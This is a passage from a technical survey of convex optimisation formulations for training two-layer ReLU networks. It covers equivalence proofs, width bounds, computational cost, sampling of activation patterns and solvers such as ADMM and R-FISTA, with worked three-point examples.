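Moving a positive factor from uⱼ to αⱼ changes only the penalty, so an optimal network must use the cheapest division. Since (‖u‖ − |α|)² is never negative,

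(‖u‖² + α²)/2 ≥ |α| ‖u‖,

with equality when ‖u‖ = |α|. With the rescaled vector w = |α|u, the cheapest penalty for a unit is therefore β‖w‖. This is a convex function of w, and the output weight has disappeared from it except for its sign.

### The full convex program

Let D₁, …, D_P be the diagonal matrices of the P patterns. Each pattern gets two weight vectors, vₖ for a unit with output sign +1 and wₖ for a unit with output sign −1. The full convex program is:

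minimise ½ ‖ Σₖ DₖX(vₖ − wₖ) − y ‖² + β Σₖ (‖vₖ‖ + ‖wₖ‖) over v₁, w₁, …, v_P, w_P,

subject to (2Dₖ − I)Xvₖ ≥ 0 and (2Dₖ − I)Xwₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

The first term is convex because the predictions are linear in the unknown vectors. The lengths are also convex, and the constraints are the same sign constraints as before. This is a second-order cone program, which standard software can solve.

The convex program only needs to list the patterns of a single unit, because the units don't interact before the output. On the training points, a unit with pattern Dₖ and rescaled weights w contributes ±DₖXw, regardless of the other units. Exhaustive search has to try combinations of patterns only because it must choose a pattern for each of the m units. The full program includes a weight vector for every pattern with either sign, and a zero vector means that the network has no such unit. In *The Convex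 Landscape of Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci (2023) describe this step from the joint patterns of m units to the patterns of one unit as the crucial observation.

Limiting the number of non-zero vectors would make the problem non-convex. For example, if two solutions each have one non-zero vector, belonging to different patterns, the point halfway between them has two, which violates a limit of one. Without the limit, the problem is convex, but the program cannot enforce a chosen width.

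The penalty still keeps most vectors at zero. Giving a zero vector a small length t adds βt to the penalty, so it lowers the objective only if the training loss falls by more than β per unit of length. A penalty on the squared length would add only about t² and would tend to make many vectors slightly non-zero. Statisticians use the same kind of penalty, called the group lasso, to select whole groups of variables.

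### Why the optimal values agree

*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) proves the equivalence directly, using one construction that goes from a network to the program and another that goes back. It does not need the duality theory used in the original proof.

Start with any network of any width. Rescale each unit to w = |α|u and assign it to a pattern whose sign constraints w satisfies. If w lies on a boundary between patterns, any of the neighbouring ones will do. Now suppose that two units with vectors w and w′ have the same pattern D and the same output sign. We can replace them by one unit with the vector w + w′:

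- **The constraints still hold.** Adding (2D − I)Xw ≥ 0 and (2D − I)Xw′ ≥ 0 gives (2D − I)X(w + w′) ≥ 0, so the sum stays in the same cone.
- **The outputs on the training points stay the same,** because DXw + DXw′ = DX(w + w′).
- **The penalty does not rise,** because ‖w + w′‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + ‖w′‖ by the triangle inequality.

After all such mergers, each pattern and sign has at most one vector. These vectors satisfy the constraints of the full program, and their objective is at most that of the original network. The program's optimal value is therefore a lower bound on the objective of a network of any width.

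For example, on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the units max(0, x + 2) and max(0, 2 − x) are both active. Their vectors, (1, 2) and (−1, 2), each have length about 2.24, for a total of about 4.47. The merged vector (0, 4) has length 4 and gives the same output, 4, at all three points. The two networks can differ at other inputs. At x = −3, the original units add up to 5, while the merged unit gives 4.

For the way back, take any solution of the program and turn each non-zero vector into one hidden unit:

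vₖ becomes u = vₖ/√‖vₖ‖ with α = √‖vₖ‖, and wₖ becomes u = wₖ/√‖wₖ‖ with α = −√‖wₖ‖.

The sign constraints ensure that the real ReLU outputs ±DₖXw on the training points, as in the fixed-pattern program. Since u and α have equal size √‖vₖ‖, their weight decay is (β/2)(‖vₖ‖ + ‖vₖ‖) = β‖vₖ‖, so the network's objective equals the program's. If the network has enough units for all the non-zero vectors of some optimal solution, the two optimal values are the same.

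The triangle inequality is strict unless the two vectors point in the same direction. Units with the same pattern and sign must therefore be parallel in an optimal network, since merging them would otherwise reduce the penalty. Wang and colleagues use this kind of argument to describe every optimal network, provided the width is sufficient. Each such network comes from an optimal solution of the convex program, up to reordering the units and splitting some of them into parallel copies.

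Pilanci and Ergen state the theorem for any convex loss, since the argument does not depend on squared error. Ergen and Pilanci extend it to units that multiply negative inputs by a fixed slope κ < ½, so the entries of D for inactive points are κ instead of 0. The condition κ < ½ makes 2κ − 1 negative, so (2D − I)Xw ≥ 0 still forces the right signs. This covers the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive κ, and the absolute value, which has κ = −1.

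### Three points again

The three-point problem has six patterns. Each has two vectors with two entries, a and b, and each vector must satisfy three sign constraints. The full program therefore has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 variables and 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 inequalities.

For β = 0.1 and the labels 0, 2 and 1, an optimal solution has three non-zero vectors out of twelve.

| Pattern | Output sign | Vector (a, b) | Resulting unit |
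|---|---|---|---|
| all | +1 | (0, 1.7) | 1.304 max(0, 1.304) |
| first only | −1 | (−1.6, 0) | −1.265 max(0, −1.265x) |
| third only | −1 | (0.6, 0) | −0.775 max(0, 0.775x) |

Together they compute 1.7 − 1.6 max(0, −x) − 0.6 max(0, x), which gives 0.1, 1.7 and 1.1 on the training points. Half the squared error is 0.055 and the penalty is 0.1 × (1.7 + 1.6 + 0.6) = 0.39, for a total of 0.445.

The two-unit networks from the first section fit the data perfectly but need larger weights. Even with their inner and outer weights balanced, max(0, 2x + 2) − max(0, 3x) has an objective of 0.583, and max(0, 2 − x) − max(0, −3x) has 0.524. Another two-unit network, max(0, 1.674 − 0.543x) − max(0, −2.117x), trades some error for smaller weights and reaches 0.454. A single unit cannot get below 0.75, because its squared error is at least 1.5.

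### The original proof and its certificate

Pilanci and Ergen reached the program through duality, a technique for finding lower bounds on a minimum. Their bound uses one number νᵢ per training point. Suppose the vector ν satisfies

|ν · max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for every u of length at most 1.

Then every network, however wide, has an objective of at least ν·y − ½‖ν‖². Let f be the vector of the network's outputs. The squared length of (y − f) − ν is not negative, so ½‖y − f‖² ≥ ν·(y − f) − ½‖ν‖². The condition on ν gives ν·f ≤ β Σⱼ |αⱼ| ‖uⱼ‖, and the right-hand side is at most the weight decay penalty. Adding the two inequalities gives the bound.

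For the three-point problem with β = 0.1, the vector ν = (−0.1, 0.3, −0.1) works. When all three points are active, ν · max(0, Xu) equals −0.1(b − a) + 0.3b − 0.1(a + b) = 0.1b, which is at most 0.1 when u has length 1. The other patterns are as quick to check. The bound is 0.5 − 0.055 = 0.445, which equals the objective of the solution above, so that solution is a global optimum.

The dual problem is to find the ν that gives the best lower bound. It has n variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each u. Pilanci and Ergen divide the vectors u into P cones, one for each activation pattern. Inside cone k, ν · max(0, Xu) equals ν · DₖXu, which is linear in u, so maximizing it over the cone is a convex problem. The dual of that problem replaces the cone's infinitely many constraints with a finite set. Taking the dual of the whole problem again gives the full convex program. Converting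 its solution into a network, as above, shows that the lower bound equals the objective value of the best network of sufficient width.

Pilanci and Ergen note that the dual also bounds how far any given network is from the optimum, however the network was trained. For example, if gradient descent on the three points reaches 0.454, that is at most 0.009 above the best possible value.

### How many units the network needs

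The theorem of Pilanci and Ergen requires m ≥ m*, where m* is the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any optimal solution. There are 2P vectors, but m* is usually far smaller. The paper first states that m* is at most n, then derives a bound of n + 1. The derivation treats the network as a weighted average over infinitely many possible units. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n dimensions can be written as a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them.

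Mishkin and Pilanci give the tighter limit m* ≤ n and a procedure that removes surplus units. Suppose an optimal solution has more than n non-zero vectors. Each vector contributes a list of n outputs, and more than n such lists are always linearly dependent, so some coefficients cⱼ, not all zero, make the lists multiplied by cⱼ add up to zero. Multiplying the jth vector by 1 − tcⱼ for small t therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

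The penalty changes linearly with t. Since the solution is optimal, the penalty cannot fall for positive or negative t, so it is constant. We can therefore move t away from zero until one of the factors 1 − tcⱼ reaches zero, which removes a unit without changing the penalty. Repeating this leaves at most n units.

The three-point problem shows that the limit of n cannot be lowered in general. Only units whose vectors point in the directions (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) can attain equality in the dual bound, and the optimum needs all three. So m* = 3 = n, although two units are enough to fit the labels exactly.

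Stronger weight decay can reduce the number of units needed. For β up to 0.25, the three vectors have lengths 2 − 3β, 2 − 4β and 1 − 4β. The last length reaches zero at β = 0.25, so two units are then enough. For β ≥ √10 ≈ 3.16, all the weights of the best network are zero. The number of units also depends on the labels. Wang and colleagues give an example without biases, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), labels 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. It also has six patterns, 24 variables and 36 inequalities, but the optimal solution has only one non-zero vector, (0.86, −0.79), so one unit is enough.

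For m < m*, the program's optimal value is strictly below the best objective value a network of width m can reach. If such a network matched the program's value, merging its units would give an optimal solution of the program with at most m non-zero vectors, which contradicts the definition of m*. For the three points at β = 0.1, the program's optimal value is 0.445. Two units can get close to this, but a single unit cannot get below 0.75.

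m* is unknown until the program has been solved. If a solution has at most m non-zero vectors after pruning, it yields an optimal network of width m. If more than m remain, m may still be large enough, because pruning stops when the remaining contributions are linearly independent, and a different optimal solution may have fewer non-zero vectors. Mishkin and Pilanci give a condition on the data under which every fully pruned solution has the same number of non-zero vectors.

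### Size and cost

In general, the program has 2dP variables and 2nP inequalities, where d is the number of columns of X, including the column of ones. The table uses data in general position.

| Training points n | Columns of X | Patterns P | Variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 36 |
| 20 | 3 | 382 | 2,292 | 15,280 |
| 100 | 3 | 9,902 | 59,412 | 1,980,400 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 999,002 | 5,994,012 | 2.0 × 10⁹ |
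| 100 | 10 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹³ | 7.6 × 10¹⁴ |

For 20 points in the plane, a single convex program with 2,292 variables covers every possible network width. Exhaustive search would require solving about 446 million programs just for networks with three units, but it would find the best such network, which the single convex program may not.

Pilanci and Ergen give the complexity of a standard interior-point solver as O(d³r³(n/r)^(3r)). This is roughly the cube of the number of variables, with P replaced by the simpler bound from the section on counting patterns. By this formula, doubling the number of training points multiplies the work by 2⁹ = 512 at rank r = 3 and by 2³⁰, about a billion, at r = 10. P actually grows more slowly than the bound, by one power of n, which reduces these factors to 64 and about 134 million. Mishkin and Pilanci call the program intractable in practice unless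 the data have low rank.

The running time does not depend on the number of units m, but its exponent, 3r, is large. Exhaustive search needs about n^(dm) programs, where d is the input dimension, so it can have the smaller exponent for one or two units. The full program is faster for wide networks, where exhaustive search is infeasible.

### Why this does not contradict the hardness results

Solving the full program takes time polynomial in n for a fixed rank, even though training with two inputs is NP-hard. Froese and Hertrich attribute the difference to the weight decay and the width, which may have to be as large as the number of training points.

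Froese and Hertrich's own illustration shows the difference in width. It has 279 training points, and the question is whether 32 units can fit them perfectly. With two inputs and a bias, one unit can produce at most 77,564 patterns, so the full program has at most 465,384 variables, a large number but one that grows only polynomially with the data. However, its solution may use up to 279 units, and if it uses more than 32, we still don't know whether 32 would have been enough. The convex program leaves out the limit on the number of units, which is what makes the problem hard.

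Making the weight decay very small does not restore the requirement. Froese and Hertrich note that a network with n units can fit any n distinct inputs exactly, so the program's optimal value approaches zero as β does, whatever the labels. This limit is useless as a lower bound on the training loss of a narrow network. In the three-point problem, the bound would be 0, but the best single unit has a squared error of 1.5.

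Pilanci and Ergen describe their result as an "exponential improvement over the state of the art", referring to Arora and colleagues' algorithm and another method from 2018. This is fair for wide networks with weight decay. Exhaustive search can also handle this objective if each fixed-pattern program includes the penalty β Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖, but its running time grows exponentially with m, while the full program's running time does not grow with m. The description is misleading as a general comparison of the two algorithms, because Arora and colleagues minimise the plain training loss for any chosen width, and the full program cannot replace their method when m is below m*. When m is at least n and the inputs are distinct, a perfect fit always exists, so the plain loss needs no search and the wide problem is interesting only with weight decay.

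Pilanci and Ergen also write, citing Boob and colleagues, that nobody can improve on the exponential dependence on the dimension unless P = NP, "even for m=2". But Boob and colleagues' proof concerns two hidden units followed by another ReLU, without weight decay. It shows that a narrow network is hard to train, but leaves open how quickly one could solve the wide, regularised problem.

### Do convolutional filters keep the rank small?

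Pilanci and Ergen give convolutional networks as an example where the rank is small. Their theorem for convolutional ReLU networks covers only the special case where each image patch has its own label, so the patches act as separate training points. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) treats a more common network, which applies each filter to all K patches of an image and sums the results.

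The program uses a matrix that stacks the K patches from each of the n images, giving nK rows and h columns, where h is the number of weights in a filter. A filter's pattern records which of the nK patches activate it. Once the pattern is fixed, the sum over an image's patches is linear in the filter weights, so the same merging and splitting arguments apply. The program has 2hP variables and 2nKP inequalities. The matrix's rank is at most h, however large the images are, and for a fixed filter size the program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of images, their size and the number of filters.

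The rank can be higher than the papers suggest. Both 2020 papers use 9 for 3 × 3 filters, and in 2023 Ergen and Pilanci still describe the rank as bounded by the "spatial length of a filter", but this is correct only if the input has a single channel. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights per channel, so it has 27 weights on a colour image and 576 on 64 feature channels. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 images with 100 patches each to these filters.

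| 3 × 3 filter on | Weights h | Patterns P | Cost factor when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 channel | 9 | 5 × 10³⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 3 channels | 27 | 5 × 10¹⁰³ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 64 channels | 576 | 5 × 10¹⁵³⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁵²⁰ |

The theorem still holds, because the number of channels is also constant for a given network. But even the first row is far beyond what any computer can handle, so running in polynomial time is little help here.

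Ergen and Pilanci also argue that sharing weights across patches makes the number of patterns much smaller than in a fully connected network. That holds when there are many more images than inputs per image, but it can fail for small datasets. One of Pilanci and Ergen's tests uses 195 colour images with 3,072 inputs each and filters of size 4 × 4 × 3, which have 48 weights. A fully connected unit without a bias can produce at most 2¹⁹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁸ patterns on these images. Each filter is applied to 64 patches per image, or 12,480 in total, and can produce up to 2 × 10¹³³ patterns, because the 64-fold increase in rows outweighs the lower rank. Pilanci and Ergen ran this test with a small selection of patterns.

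### When merging units fails

The proof of equivalence works only if merging two units does not raise the penalty. In June 2026, Yin and Lesage-Landry studied a penalty that merging can raise. To make networks resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause a large error, their penalty limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input.

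A merged unit agrees with the original units on the training points, but the Lipschitz constant also depends on what happens between them. Take training inputs at 0, 1 and 2 and the network

max(0, x − 0.2) + max(0, x − 0.8) − max(0, x − 0.6).

Its slope is 0 or 1 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The two positive units have the same pattern, and merging them gives max(0, 2x − 1). The outputs at 0, 1 and 2 stay the same, but the slope between 0.5 and 0.6 is now 2.

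Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so Yin and Lesage-Landry penalise an upper bound. They add β₂ρ to the squared error, where β₂ sets the strength of the penalty and √ρ is at least the Lipschitz constant. Write α for the vector of output weights, U for the matrix of the units' input weights without biases, and T for a diagonal matrix with one auxiliary positive number per unit. The bound is valid if

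2T − ααᵀ − TUUᵀT/ρ

has no negative eigenvalues. This condition contains products of unknowns. To get a convex program, Yin and Lesage-Landry fix T and the sizes of the output weights as well as the patterns and output signs.

Merging units can raise the penalty even when it doesn't change the network's function. For example, if two identical units each have one input, slope 1 and output weight 1, and both entries of T are 2, the smallest valid ρ is 4, which gives the exact Lipschitz constant of 2. Merging them into the first unit makes the slopes 2 and 0. This leaves the function unchanged but raises the smallest valid ρ to 6. Deleting the second unit lowers it only to 5.33. Choosing a new T for the merged unit would bring it back to 4, but the program is convex only while T is fixed.

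For this reason, Yin and Lesage-Landry allow the same pattern to appear several times in the program, each time with its own weight vector. Their equivalence theorem requires the list to contain each pattern, with the right output sign, at least as often as an optimal network uses it. These counts are unknown before training, so they start from a trained network's patterns and signs, keeping any repetitions. They then alternate between finding the best T for the current weights and solving the convex program for new weights. These steps never make the objective worse, but they leave the patterns unchanged.

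With weight decay, the usual construction gives each pattern both a positive and a negative vector, so the m patterns of a trained network can produce up to 2m units. This makes it unclear whether an improvement comes from better weights or from a larger network. Yin and Lesage-Landry also avoid this problem by giving each pattern only the sign it had in the trained network, which keeps the width at m.

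## 2020 to 2026: solving the program with a sample of the patterns

Taking the patterns from a trained network, as Yin and Lesage-Landry do, keeps the convex program small. Nearly all real datasets need a shortcut like this. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) gives an example with 300 training points and ten inputs. A unit can produce up to 9.6 × 10¹⁶ patterns, so the full convex program has about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ variables, which would take about 15 million terabytes to store. In their experiment, a random selection of patterns corresponding to about 30 units was enough to reach a low objective.

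### Drawing patterns at random

Pilanci and Ergen proposed the usual remedy in their 2020 paper:

1. Draw S random weight vectors g with independent, normally distributed entries (Gaussian vectors).
2. For each vector, record on which training points xᵢ·g ≥ 0, and remove duplicate patterns.
3. Solve the convex program with these patterns only.
4. Turn each non-zero vector of the solution into a hidden unit, as for the full program.

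With S = 100, this sampled program has 2,000 variables and 60,000 inequalities for Kim and Pilanci's example.

Leaving out a pattern is equivalent to forcing its two vectors to be zero in the full program, so the sampled program's optimal value is never below the full program's. The sign constraints still hold, so every solution gives a ReLU network with at most 2S units, and the network's objective equals the value the solver returns. That value is therefore an upper bound on the best wide network's objective.

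Sampling the patterns loses the lower bound, because a network with a pattern outside the sample may well achieve a lower objective value than the sampled program's optimum. A global optimum of the sampled program is guaranteed to be optimal only among networks whose units all have sampled patterns.

In the three-point problem, a sample can miss patterns required for the optimal solution. For β = 0.1, that solution has one vector strictly inside the region of the pattern "all" and two on the boundary b = 0. One boundary vector, (−1.6, 0), satisfies the constraints of both "first only" and "first two". The other, (0.6, 0), satisfies those of both "third only" and "last two". The sample therefore has to include "all" and at least one pattern from each of these pairs. A Gaussian vector (a, b) is equally likely to point in any direction, so each draw produces "all" with probability 1/4, a pattern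 from the first pair with probability 1/4, and one from the second pair with probability 1/4. Ten draws are enough with probability 83%, and 20 draws with probability 99%. If the only patterns missing are "third only" and "last two", the best objective is 0.454 instead of 0.445. If the only ones missing are "first only" and "first two", it is 0.505.

A poor sample can do much more harm on real data. Yin and Lesage-Landry trained networks of 100 units by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of training points, and then solved convex programs with patterns from these networks. One program used all 100 patterns, each with its original output sign. The other used a random 50 of them, each with both signs, so the width was again at most 100. The table compares each program's average objective over ten trials, with weight decay, to that of SGD.

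| Dataset | All 100 patterns | Random 50 of them |
|---|---|---|
| servo | 23.7% lower | 14.0% lower |
| machine | 9.7% lower | 5.6% lower |
| solar | 3.8% lower | 3.2% higher |
| rastrigin (synthetic) | 3.9% lower | 13.1% higher |
| wine | 1.6% lower | 75.6% higher |

The result is guaranteed to be no worse than the trained network it starts from only if the program uses all 100 patterns. Solving the program to optimality with 50 patterns does not make up for the missing ones. With the Lipschitz penalty, the 50-pattern programs did worse than the starting network on all five datasets.

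### Dropping the sign constraints

Most of the difficulty of solving a sampled program comes from its sign constraints. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study what happens without them. Each pattern then needs only one vector uₖ = vₖ − wₖ, because only the difference affects the predictions and ‖vₖ − wₖ‖ is at most ‖vₖ‖ + ‖wₖ‖. The program becomes

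minimise ½ ‖ Σₖ DₖXuₖ − y ‖² + β Σₖ ‖uₖ‖ over u₁, …, u_S.

This problem is an unconstrained group lasso, for which fast methods exist. Solving it trains a network of gated ReLUs, the units from the first section whose active region does not depend on their own weights. Each unit's gate is the random vector that produced its pattern, and it stays fixed during training. Running the network on new inputs requires the gates as well as the weights.

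To turn a gated unit into ReLU units, Mishkin and colleagues write its vector u as a difference v − w, where v and w both satisfy the sign constraints of the unit's pattern. Two ReLU units, one with vector v and output sign +1 and the other with vector w and output sign −1, then together give the same outputs as the gated unit on the training points. Such a pair exists if some vector c satisfies all the constraints strictly, because v = u + tc and w = tc then both satisfy them for a large enough number t.

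For example, the gated unit from the first section has the pattern "last two" and the weights (−1, 2), and it fits the three points exactly. The shortest pair for it is v = (2, 2) and w = (3, 0), which gives the same perfect fit as before, max(0, 2x + 2) − max(0, 3x). The two networks differ between the training points. At x = −0.5, where the gate opens, the gated unit's output jumps from 0 to 2.5, while the ReLU network's output passes through 1.

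The conversion preserves the training loss but increases the penalty. In the example, the total length rises from 2.24 to 5.83. For β = 0.1, the best gated unit with this pattern has an objective of 0.214, below the ReLU optimum of 0.445. Conversion raises the objective to 0.543, which is above that optimum.

Mishkin and colleagues prove that without weight decay, the gated and the ordinary program have the same optimal value, so the conversion does not increase the objective. They also prove that a suitable subset of the patterns is enough to reach this value. The subset can leave out every pattern whose constraints no vector satisfies strictly. For example, with one input feature, no bias and training points at −1 and 1, only w = 0 makes xᵢ·w ≥ 0 at both points. They call the cones of such patterns singular and show that each one lies inside a non-singular cone, so it adds no new solutions.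 Random Gaussian vectors fall into singular cones with probability zero.

With weight decay, how much conversion can raise the objective depends on how narrow the cones are. If the rows of X are linearly independent, the two new vectors have a total length of at most 2‖u‖, so conversion at most doubles the objective. When there are more training points than dimensions, no constant factor works for all data, because many constraints can make a cone arbitrarily narrow. Mishkin and colleagues prove that, for a suitable set of patterns, the ReLU optimum is at least the gated optimum and exceeds it by at most 2βκ Σₖ ‖uₖ‖. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of a matrix made from some of the rows of X, and it is large when the cones are narrow. The gap between the two optima closes as β approaches zero.

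### How many patterns are enough

Mishkin and colleagues also show that a sampled program finds the true optimum for a network of width m under two conditions. The sample must contain all the patterns used by at least one optimal network of that width, and the program's solution must have at most m non-zero vectors. The proof uses the same merging and splitting as the proof for the full program.

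The condition can hold even for widths where the full program doesn't help. In the three-point problem with β = 0.1, a sample containing only the pattern "all" yields the best single unit, whereas the full program returns three units. The condition explains why a small sample can succeed, but we can't use it to choose the sample because nobody knows the patterns of an optimal network before training.

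*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) bounds the probability that one more random pattern lowers the objective. A short argument gives the order of magnitude. Suppose we draw S + 1 patterns independently. Some optimal solution of the resulting program has at most n non-zero vectors, so it needs at most n of the patterns. Each pattern is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the probability that the last one is needed is at most n/(S + 1). For 1,000 training points and 10,000 patterns, one more pattern therefore has a less than 10% chance of lowering the objective. This figure is an average over possible samples, whereas the paper's theorem applies to the particular sample drawn. With about 20,000 patterns, the theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that the next pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the objective.

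This is a stopping rule, and it does not bound the distance to the full program's optimum, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest applying the bound repeatedly to cover many additional patterns, but the probabilities add up, so the argument gives no useful limit for another 10,000 patterns in the example. A pattern that random vectors almost never produce could also lower the objective a lot.

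Bai and colleagues' experiment on sample size is less informative than it looks, because 40 points in the plane allow few patterns. They drew the points at random, trained with the hinge loss and varied the number of patterns from 4 to 2,048. From 128 patterns on, the 15 runs gave consistently low losses. They compare 128 with a maximum of 11,239 patterns, but that figure comes from the loose bound for rank 2. The exact maximum is 80, or 1,562 with a bias, so 128 patterns were at least 8% of all those possible. In high dimensions, a sample could cover only a far smaller share.

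Kim and Pilanci were the first to bound how far a polynomial-time method's result can be from the optimum. They assume that the entries of X are independent standard normal variables, that n/d equals a constant c ≥ 1, and that d is sufficiently large. The network's width m must be at least m*, the number of units in an optimal solution of the full program, and at least 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), where δ is a small failure probability. With high probability, the sampled program with m/2 random patterns then has an optimal value of at most C√(log 2n) times the true optimum, for some constant C. An interior-point solver solves the sampled program in O(d³m³) time, which is polynomial in every dimension of the problem.

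The proof uses the gated program. Let M be the average of DXXᵀD over the patterns D generated by random Gaussian vectors. With enough sampled patterns, the gated network can fit the labels with a total vector length of about ‖y‖/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M. Even with every pattern, the objective cannot fall much below β‖y‖/√Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. For Gaussian data, λ and Λ both grow in proportion to d, so the optimal value of the sampled gated program is within a constant factor of the full program's.

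Kim and Pilanci then convert the gated units into pairs of ReLU units. They show that randomly drawn cones of Gaussian data are rarely very thin, although cones in general can be arbitrarily thin. The logarithm comes from the conversion, which lengthens the vectors by a factor of at most 2 + 200c√(c log 2n).

The theorem's constants are too large to predict what happens at realistic sizes. For n = d = 1,000 and δ = 1%, it requires more than 7,000 patterns, and multiplying the factors in the proof gives a guarantee of about 7,000 times the optimum. The theorem is more useful for showing how the problem scales. If m* is small, the number of patterns needed grows only about as fast as log n, while the full program's size grows exponentially with the rank. The assumption on the data also excludes many common cases, such as a fixed input dimension with a growing number of training points.

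*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* overstates these results. According to the paper, the sampled program has the same solution as the original problem "under mild conditions", and the difference is "negligible" even when the two are not equal. But requiring the sample to contain every pattern of an optimal network is a strong condition, and Kim and Pilanci prove only a growing factor for Gaussian data.

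Restricting the network can make sampling unnecessary. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of patterns. Suppose there are 100 training points with ten inputs each, and each unit has no bias and uses only two of the inputs. There are 45 pairs of inputs, and each pair allows at most 200 patterns, so the total is at most 9,000, compared with 3.8 × 10¹² for unrestricted units.

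### Using the training points to choose patterns

A Gaussian vector lands in a region with probability proportional to the region's angular size, so random sampling tends to miss narrow regions. In *Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) sample patterns in a way that depends less on size. They choose d − 1 training points at random, compute a vector v perpendicular to all of them, and add its pattern to the sample. In three dimensions, v is the cross product of the two chosen points, and geometric algebra extends this product to higher dimensions. The method in effect picks a random crossing of the hyperplanes used earlier to list all the patterns.

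The idea comes from a 2023 result by Pilanci about networks that penalise the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. With that penalty, at least one optimal network consists entirely of units whose weight vectors are such cross products. This need not be true with the usual weight decay. In the three-point solution, for example, the vector (0, 1.7) is not perpendicular to any row of X.

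Wang and colleagues analyse the method for two weights, where a cross product is a training point rotated by 90 degrees in either direction. They state that each of the 2n patterns then has probability 1/(2n). With Gaussian vectors, the least likely pattern typically has a probability of order 1/n², or about 1 in 20,000 for 100 random training points. For the same points, uniform sampling would find all 200 patterns after about 1,180 draws on average. In general it would take about 2n log(2n) draws, slightly more than the order n that Wang and colleagues give.

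The procedure needs a small correction to achieve this. The chosen training point has xᵢ·v = 0, and the rule as printed always counts it as active. In the three-point problem, "all" therefore comes up with probability 1/3, "none" never comes up, and the other four patterns have the stated probability of 1/6. Missing "none" is harmless, but for three points in directions 120 degrees apart, the procedure never finds the three patterns with a single active point. Turning every v slightly clockwise moves it off the boundary, so each region comes up exactly once among the 2n possible vectors.

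Wang and colleagues expect a similar advantage in higher dimensions but do not analyze this case. Computing a cross product there takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a large linear system, so they compress the data to about 100 dimensions with a random matrix, compute the cross product of the compressed points and map the result back. The resulting vector is still exactly perpendicular to the chosen training points, but there are now only 99 of them.

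On a two-dimensional spiral of 160 points, with 200 sampled patterns, their method traced the boundary between the classes better than Gaussian sampling did.

### Solvers and their cost per step

General-purpose software such as MOSEK solves these programs with an interior-point method. Each step solves a system of linear equations in all 2dS variables, and the work grows with the cube of their number. The method needs few steps and reaches high precision, but a single step may require too much computation.

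Bai and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into parts with simple solutions. It keeps one copy of the weight vectors for fitting the labels and another for the penalty, as well as separate variables for the quantities that the sign constraints require to be non-negative. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Update the first copy by solving a linear system that balances the training loss against agreement with the other variables.
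2. Shorten each vector in the second copy, setting it to zero if it is short enough, and replace negative values of the constraint variables by zero.
3. Adjust a set of multipliers that penalise the remaining disagreement.

With squared error, the matrix of the linear system never changes, so ADMM factorises it once, in cubic time, and each later iteration takes only quadratic time. Until ADMM converges, the vectors may slightly violate the sign constraints, so the program's value can differ from the network's true objective. In a small test with six training points, five inputs and eight patterns, ADMM reached a precision of 10⁻³ within 25 iterations.

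For the gated program, Mishkin and colleagues use an accelerated proximal gradient method called R-FISTA. Each step moves the vectors against the gradient of the training loss and then shortens them, as in the second step of ADMM. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), and there is no linear system to solve. To come within ε of the optimum, the method needs on the order of 1/√ε steps, compared with 1/ε² for a simple subgradient method. For ε = 0.0001, that means 100 steps instead of 100 million, ignoring constants.

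Mishkin and colleagues train ordinary ReLU networks with an augmented Lagrangian method. They add a penalty for violated sign constraints to the objective, minimise the sum with R-FISTA, update the multipliers and repeat. The alternative is to solve the gated program and convert the result to a ReLU network. Finding the shortest pairs of vectors for this conversion with MOSEK took 38 to 150 seconds on five small datasets. An approximate conversion was about a hundred times faster and gave similar test accuracy.

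The table compares the work per step, ignoring constant factors. The last column is for a task from Bai and colleagues' experiments, with 11,809 images of 784 pixels each and 24 sampled patterns.

| Solver | Units | Work per step | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point | ReLU | (2dS)³ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| ADMM, after factorising | ReLU | (2dS)² | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| Augmented Lagrangian, inner step | ReLU | 2ndS | 4 × 10⁸ |
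| R-FISTA | gated | ndS | 2 × 10⁸ |
| SGD, one pass over the data | ReLU | nmd, with m = 2S | 4 × 10⁸ |

ADMM also has to store its matrix, which in this example has 37,632 rows and columns and takes up about 11 gigabytes. CRONOS, a GPU solver that Feng and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the factorisation. According to *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, it runs ADMM but solves each linear system approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply vectors by the matrix. After K iterations its error is at most proportional to 1/K, provided the errors in solving the linear systems shrink fast enough. Bai and colleagues prove a faster rate for their version of ADMM. When the loss is smooth and strictly convex, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each iteration.

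### Experiments against gradient descent

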